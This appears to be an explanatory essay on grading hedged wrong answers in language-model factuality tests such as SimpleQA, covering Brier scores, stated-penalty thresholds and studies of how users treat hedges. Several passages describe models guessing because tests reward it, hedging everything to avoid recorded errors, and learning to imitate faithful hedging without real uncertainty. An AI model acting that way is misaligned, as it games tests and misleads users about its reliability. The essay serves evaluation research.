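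OpenAI's advice on numbers also conflicts with SimpleQA's marking. OpenAI tells models to use words like "about" and "around" for quantities they are unsure of, and approves of "over 100 species" as an answer about ice-age extinctions. On SimpleQA, an answer like that can count as not attempted even if it is true.

The ranking is part of the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, announced tests of how well models follow the Spec. SimpleQA cannot be used to check whether a model follows the ranking, because it gives confident and hedged errors the same label.

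### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

To learn whether models warn users about their mistakes, researchers must record hedges and errors separately. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model received 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

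Two of the researchers marked whether each answer was right and classified its wording. They labeled answers with phrases like "I think" or "might" as "hedged", those with words like "definitely" as "assertive", and everything in between, including plain statements, as "qualified". As in SimpleQA, they graded any answer that named a candidate as right or wrong, even if it was hedged.

Most wrong answers (75.3 per cent) carried no hedge, but hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7 per cent) than in right ones (11.1 per cent). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for unhedged answers. The published percentages imply the approximate counts below.

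| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

A user who ignored every hedged answer would have avoided 128 of the 518 errors but lost 72 right answers. Most hedged answers were therefore wrong, but the lack of a hedge was little reassurance, since the other 390 errors had none. Sadi and colleagues measured how well the wording separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the result was 0.56.

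The main finding depends little on the incomplete questions, which may make the test seem unfair because a model asked about "this chief" can only guess whom the user means. When the question was complete, 77.7 per cent of wrong answers still had no hedge. With incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong more often than on complete questions (52.0 per cent against 39.1), but their wrong answers were not significantly more likely to contain a hedge.

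A more serious reason for caution is that Sadi and colleagues put "likely" in the same category as plain statements, although "It was likely van Dijk" is ordinarily a hedge. The true share of wrong answers with no hedge is therefore probably somewhat below 75 per cent. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged the models from adding qualifications. The measured share ranged from 60.8 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

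Sadi and colleagues link their results to the argument that tests encourage guessing when they give no credit for declining to answer. The results fit this argument, but the study did not vary the models' training or testing, so it cannot show that marking schemes caused the results.

The study's human raters also mistook admissions of ignorance for errors. Both marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect, although under their own rules these were abstentions. They agreed on 92.5 per cent of the answers they both marked, partly because they made the same mistake. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies and had to withdraw figures they had already published.

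Results from Tao and colleagues suggest that the problem extends beyond these five models and that instructions can reduce it. They trained a small program on human ratings to estimate how confident an answer sounds, then calculated the same kind of measure for answers to ordinary factual questions. GPT-5 mini, which is not available for download, scored 0.54 and 0.57 on two sets of questions without an instruction to hedge, and 0.60 and 0.67 when told to hedge if it was uncertain. It scored higher on SimpleQA, with 0.76 without the instruction and 0.81 with it. But the calculation treats a refusal as an answer with no confidence, so part of that score may reflect when the model says "I don't know" rather than when it says "I think".

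## Whether a hedged wrong answer should count as an error

SimpleQA counts the wrong answer "I think it was Virgil van Dijk" against a model exactly as it counts "Virgil van Dijk". One argument that this is unfair draws on experiments in which listeners mostly did not call a hedged statement false when only the claim inside the hedge was false. According to this argument, a grade should follow what the model said, so a hedged wrong answer is not an error.

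### The argument against counting it

The premise about listeners holds for "might" in stories where nobody needs the answer, but it fails in the setting most like a conversation with a chatbot. When the patient with the sore throat was deciding about antibiotics, at least three quarters of Phillips and Mandelkern's participants said the doctor's hedged diagnosis was not true.

Most participants sided with the doctor in the version where someone was checking her competence, which is arguably closer to a tester's situation. But they had read that a colleague reviewed her work and found no mistakes. A tester cannot assume that a model's "probably" was justified, because that is part of what the test is meant to determine.

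The premise that a grade should follow what the model said is hard to apply consistently. If the literal content decides the grade, "I think it was van Dijk" deserves the same mark as "I think it was Wout Weghorst", which names the right player, because both are true reports of the model's opinion. A model could then get full marks by putting "It might have been" in front of any name it had not ruled out. To avoid this, a grader would have to judge right answers by the claim without the hedge and wrong ones by the whole statement, and it is hard to see what would justify treating them differently.

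Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because an answer can fail without being false. "Somebody in the Dutch team" is a true answer to the question about the goal, but it would earn no points on any test. People also thought it appropriate for Sally to take back a "might" claim that they were unwilling to call false, so they evidently recognise that a remark can be faulty without being false.

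It is also unclear why a test should have to follow ordinary judgements. Its designers can define an error in whatever way best measures what they care about, as long as they say what they counted as an error. Similarly, a driving examiner can record a fault that most passengers would not notice.

Ordinary judgements matter as evidence of what users take an answer to mean. If most people hear "I think it was van Dijk" as an answer to "Who scored?", scoring it as a remark about the model's opinions will misdescribe what the model told them. As evidence of this kind, the experiments mostly favour counting a hedged wrong answer as an error. However, they used stories about human speakers and described the evidence those speakers had, and people may interpret a chatbot's hedges differently.

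### Hedged errors as hypotheses

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving "hallucination", the usual name for a language model's factual errors, for errors the model states confidently. They treat an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. This is a better argument against counting hedged errors than one that depends on the word "false".

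Their main reason is that if every error counts, a model that is unsure can avoid errors only by declining to answer, and models are not good at picking which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data for a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. The model's confidence is well calibrated, but it separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. With a score of 0.85, the highest they found in published results for realistic factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent.

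Results from real models support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent of the questions on the Google test of questions answered from memory, but only about half of the answers it gave were right.

A model that hedges can give answers it would otherwise have to withhold. Yona and colleagues compare such a model to a doctor, whom we trust because they distinguish a diagnosis from a hunch, not because they know everything.

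This is a good reason for tests to distinguish hedged errors from confident ones, but tests should still count both, because a user who wanted the scorer's name still hasn't got it. Yona and colleagues also require the hedge to reflect the model's actual uncertainty about that particular answer. If a model hedges everything, users can't tell which answers are more doubtful, even if the hedges match its overall error rate. So a grader who sees only the words "I think it was van Dijk" cannot tell whether the hedge meets this condition.

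### The argument for counting it

The opposing argument is that a hedged wrong answer should count as an error because the user asked who scored and the model gave the wrong name, and because models would hedge everything if a hedge excused the mistake.

Users do not always ask about the claim inside the hedge. Someone who asks "What might be causing this rash?" wants a list of possibilities, and a reply naming three plausible causes is good even if two of them turn out not to be responsible. A grader should judge such a reply by whether each possibility was worth mentioning. Each SimpleQA question has a single correct answer, so graders can safely assume there that the user is asking about the claim itself, but they should not assume this for medical advice or forecasting without checking what the user wanted.

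A user who receives a hedged wrong answer has still received a wrong answer, but how much the hedge reduces the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. "It might have been van Dijk" can work as a suggestion to look up, and a user who does so loses a minute. A user who repeats the name to a friend is as badly off as if the model had been certain.

The worry that models will hedge everything is justified if hedging carries no penalty. Suppose a test gives full credit for right answers, hedged or not, but ignores hedged wrong answers. Adding "I think" would then never lower a model's score and would sometimes raise it. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time could put "I think" before every answer and have no recorded errors, but the hedges wouldn't help its users decide which answers to check.

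But this objection applies only if the test doesn't penalize hedging. A test can give hedged answers a lower score than confident ones when they are right and a higher score when they are wrong, as OpenAI's ranking of answers does. The points in this table are invented, but they follow the order of that ranking.

| Answer | If the name is right | If the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | −3 |
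| Hedged | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a plain answer earns 4*p* − 3 points on average and a hedged one earns *p* − 0.5. A hedged wrong answer still counts as an error, but it loses 0.5 points instead of 3. The model does best by saying "I don't know" when *p* is below 50 per cent, hedging when it is between 50 and about 83 per cent, and answering plainly above that. Hedging everything would be a poor strategy, because an answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 points on average if plain and only 0.45 if hedged.

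### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Much of the disagreement is due to people wanting a single mark to measure several things. A grader can judge the accuracy of a hedged claim from a single answer. Van Dijk did not score the goal, so the answer that he did is inaccurate, however the model worded it.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. If "probably" means about 70 per cent, then about three in ten of the claims a well-calibrated model makes with it will be wrong. A model that was always right when it said "probably" would be too cautious. One wrong "probably" is therefore not evidence of bad calibration.

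A hedged answer is honest if the hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues measure by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model wrongly answers "I think it was van Dijk". If it names van Dijk in eleven of twenty further attempts and other players in the remaining nine, the hedge was honest. If it names van Dijk all twenty times, the hedge understated how settled the answer was. A grader needs to see the further attempts to judge whether the hedge was honest.

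The second case shows that the most honest answer is not always the most useful one. A hedge on an answer that the model gives every time is unfaithful by this measure, but it would have helped the user here because the answer was wrong. A model that confidently and consistently names van Dijk makes what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, and an accurate report of its confidence would not have warned the user.

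Yona and colleagues also worry that models could learn to imitate faithful hedging, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Users might still benefit, since models make more mistakes about obscure things, but the hedge would reflect only the kind of question asked, not the model's uncertainty about its answer. This shortcut should score badly on a test of honesty, even though it might score well on a test of calibration.

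### A hundred answers at 70 per cent

Counting errors ignores stated confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 70 per cent confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. A grader who marks each answer right or wrong would record 30 errors, the same number as if the model had claimed 99 per cent confidence or had not stated its confidence at all.

The Brier score penalises a confident wrong answer more than a hedged one. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. If 70 per cent of answers are right and all are given at 70 per cent confidence, each right answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same answers are given at 99 per cent confidence, the right ones add almost nothing, but each wrong one adds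 0.98, and the average rises to about 0.29.

| Stated confidence | Errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every answer | 30 | 0.29 |
| 70% on every answer | 30 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 30 | 0.17 |

The models in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the one in the last row is more useful because its users know which half of its answers to check. It also gets a better Brier score, so a model that attaches the same "probably" to every answer can be calibrated and still score worse than one that hedges selectively.

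The Brier score cannot replace the count of errors, however, so the two have to be reported together. A model that named the wrong player every time with 1 per cent confidence would get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001, even though its answers would not give users the information they wanted.

Designers should also be careful about adjusting the formula. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a question-answering system in which a language model writes notes on what it knows, and a small program decides how confidently to express each one. They trained the program to estimate how likely each note is to be true, and how likely it is to be both true and useful. The system uses these estimates to choose the confidence that scores highest on average under a variant of the Brier score, which gives up to 2 points for a true and useful note but deducts at most 1 for a false one. Under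 this scoring, the best confidence for a note with a 50 per cent chance of being true is 67 per cent. If the note would be only marginally relevant even if true, so that it scores at most a quarter of a point, the best confidence drops to 20 per cent. Pham and Tran wanted this effect, but a designer who gave extra credit for right answers just to encourage helpfulness would teach models to overstate their confidence.

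### Penalties with a stated threshold

Another approach is to tell models how confident they must be to answer, rather than ask how confident they are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version of a rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The instructions for each question tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

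The penalty is chosen so that answering pays exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent gives 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake), and 90 per cent gives 9. At a threshold of zero, wrong answers cost nothing and the model should always guess, as on most current tests.

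Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations, but telling the model the penalty in the question is new. No single penalty is correct for all purposes, since a wrong name in a pub quiz matters less than a wrong drug dose. If the penalty is unstated, a test favours whichever model happens to match the designer's preference. Stating it in the instructions lets a good model adapt, so one model can be the best at every threshold.

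Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. When no rule was stated and the models were scored on ordinary accuracy, the precaution lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 percentage points, because a declined question scores zero. The table shows average points per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

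| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model scored higher when it was told the penalty, so all four could adjust to some extent, but they did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the precaution and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

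The rule gives a hedged wrong answer the full penalty, which seems fair here. A model told to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, which then replies "I think it was van Dijk", has either not followed the instruction or used a hedge that understates its confidence. A tester can also run the same questions at several thresholds and estimate the model's confidence from the threshold at which it stops answering, without interpreting any hedges.

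But real users seldom state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and they want to hear likely answers, not only near-certain ones. The rule measures whether a model withholds an answer when it should, but not whether it warns people that an answer it gives may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that tests should be adapted to handle answers such as "I would guess...".

### Turning words into probabilities

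To calculate a Brier score for answers in ordinary language, researchers have to assign a number to each hedge. Tao and colleagues did this with the small program they had trained on human ratings of 10,000 sentences, which four language models had written at various levels of confidence. On sentences it had not seen, the program's typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a number.

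These errors are small partly because Tao and colleagues removed much of the disagreement first. They collected 50,000 ratings, five per sentence, and kept only the 12,762 that were within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the sentence's level of confidence. Many of the discarded ratings probably came from inattentive raters, but some must have come from people who understood the hedge differently. The program is therefore good at predicting a typical reading of a sentence, which may differ from a particular user's reading.

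Tao and colleagues accept that an average is a poor standard, and say that either 30 or 70 per cent would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple". If the answer is wrong, it adds 0.09 to the Brier total at 30 per cent and 0.49 at 70 per cent. Averaging the two readings to 50 per cent gives 0.25, but if half the users read the phrase as 30 per cent and half as 70 per cent, the average score over users is 0.29. Averaging the readings before scoring therefore hides the extra error from using a phrase that people interpret differently.

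Researchers also disagree on what number to assign to a hedge. Tao and colleagues' instructions to raters gave 60 as an example for "I believe". An earlier method, which they used for comparison, instructs a language model to score how decisive an answer is, and gives 0.8 as the score for an answer beginning "I think". The same answers could make a model look overconfident on one scale and well calibrated on the other.

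"Might" is harder to score than "probably" because almost no success rate would show that a model had misused it. A model that says "probably" a thousand times and is right only 400 times has misused the word. But "might", read literally, fits a claim with a 5 per cent chance of being true as well as one with a 60 per cent chance. Offering a single name with "might" usually suggests that the name is the model's best guess, but the best of many candidates can still be unlikely. A score of 30 for "It might have been" is therefore mostly the researchers' convention.

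Language models may not be reliable judges of such words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), researchers asked 19 models what probabilities they associated with 11 expressions. The models gave higher probabilities than people typically do, and the gap was largest for "possible", which is close in meaning to "might". A model that converts hedges into numbers could therefore rate a cautious answer as more confident than users would.

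One way around the problem is to measure only whether a model makes more errors when its wording is more cautious. This requires ranking the hedges but not assigning each a probability. It would show whether the model's wording distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones, but not whether users understand the distinction. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time when it uses "might" and 95 per cent when it uses "probably" ranks its answers well, but will mislead anyone who takes "might" in its usual, weaker sense.

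Tao and colleagues found that models hedge much better when told to, though not all do. On SimpleQA, they used their own conversion of wording into numbers to measure the average gap between how confident a model's answers sounded and how often they were right, excluding refusals. Telling models to hedge when uncertain cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.48 to 0.34 for GPT-5 mini, but left GPT-5's at 0.47. A change as large as Claude Sonnet 4's is unlikely to come from the choice of numbers alone, and it suggests that some models have information about their own uncertainty that they don't express unless told to.

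Training can have a similar effect. Tao and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, measured how much its answers to each question varied, and trained it on sentences with hedges of matching strength. They then scored how well its wording separated right from wrong answers. On a set of ordinary factual questions, the score rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA questions, it reached only 0.58.

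### What users do with hedged answers

How much a hedge reduces the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm the hedge prevents, and evidence on this is limited. Tao and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) as showing that people adjust how much they rely on an AI system according to how confident it appears. They report that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase users' trust and satisfaction, and help them do tasks more accurately. Reliability matters because hedges that appeared at random would make people doubt right answers as often as wrong ones.

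*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) examined whether information about a model's uncertainty prompts people to check its answers. Participants had links and a search tool, and some saw how uncertain the model was, at different levels of detail. Some of those who saw this information still did not check anything. Afterwards, several participants complained that they could not tell how the system had calculated its certainty. Others had noticed that the certainty did not always match the quality of the answers, and were less willing to base decisions on it.

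These participants responded to displayed values, not to words like "might", so the results may not apply to ordinary hedges. But the complaint about mismatches is consistent with the experiments on witnesses, which suggest that people judge a source by whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The complaint is also a reason not to excuse every hedged error, since users who see badly placed hedges learn to ignore the well-placed ones.

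*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping people deal with uncertainty in long answers, notes that hedges help users notice uncertainty but leave them to decide which doubtful parts deserve attention and what to do about them. This is a bigger problem in a two-page report with fifteen hedges than in a one-line answer.

A more specific warning than "I think" could help, because a phrase such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo" gives the user something to correct. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model's wording should show whether it does not remember a fact or is unsure what the user meant. Models seldom do this. When Sadi and colleagues left out the person or thing a question was about, the models answered 471 times without asking for clarification, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption.

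Some developers may object that users prefer confident answers and will see hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model need not hedge everywhere, and can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. This seems right as a reason to hedge selectively, but users' preference for confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are better off. Collins and Hahn did not find that hedging clearly protects human speakers, which suggests that developers should not expect hedges to preserve users' trust after a mistake either.

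An experiment to set the penalty for hedged errors would give people the same wrong answers stated plainly, hedged with "I think", hedged with "might", or replaced with "I don't know". It would record how many people adopted each answer, how many checked it, and how much the mistake harmed them. It would also need to include right answers, because hedges can stop people from believing those too. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users adopted a plain wrong answer and 40 adopted a hedged one. A tester could then reasonably halve the penalty for a hedged error, and reduce the credit for a hedged right answer by however much the hedge reduced its adoption.
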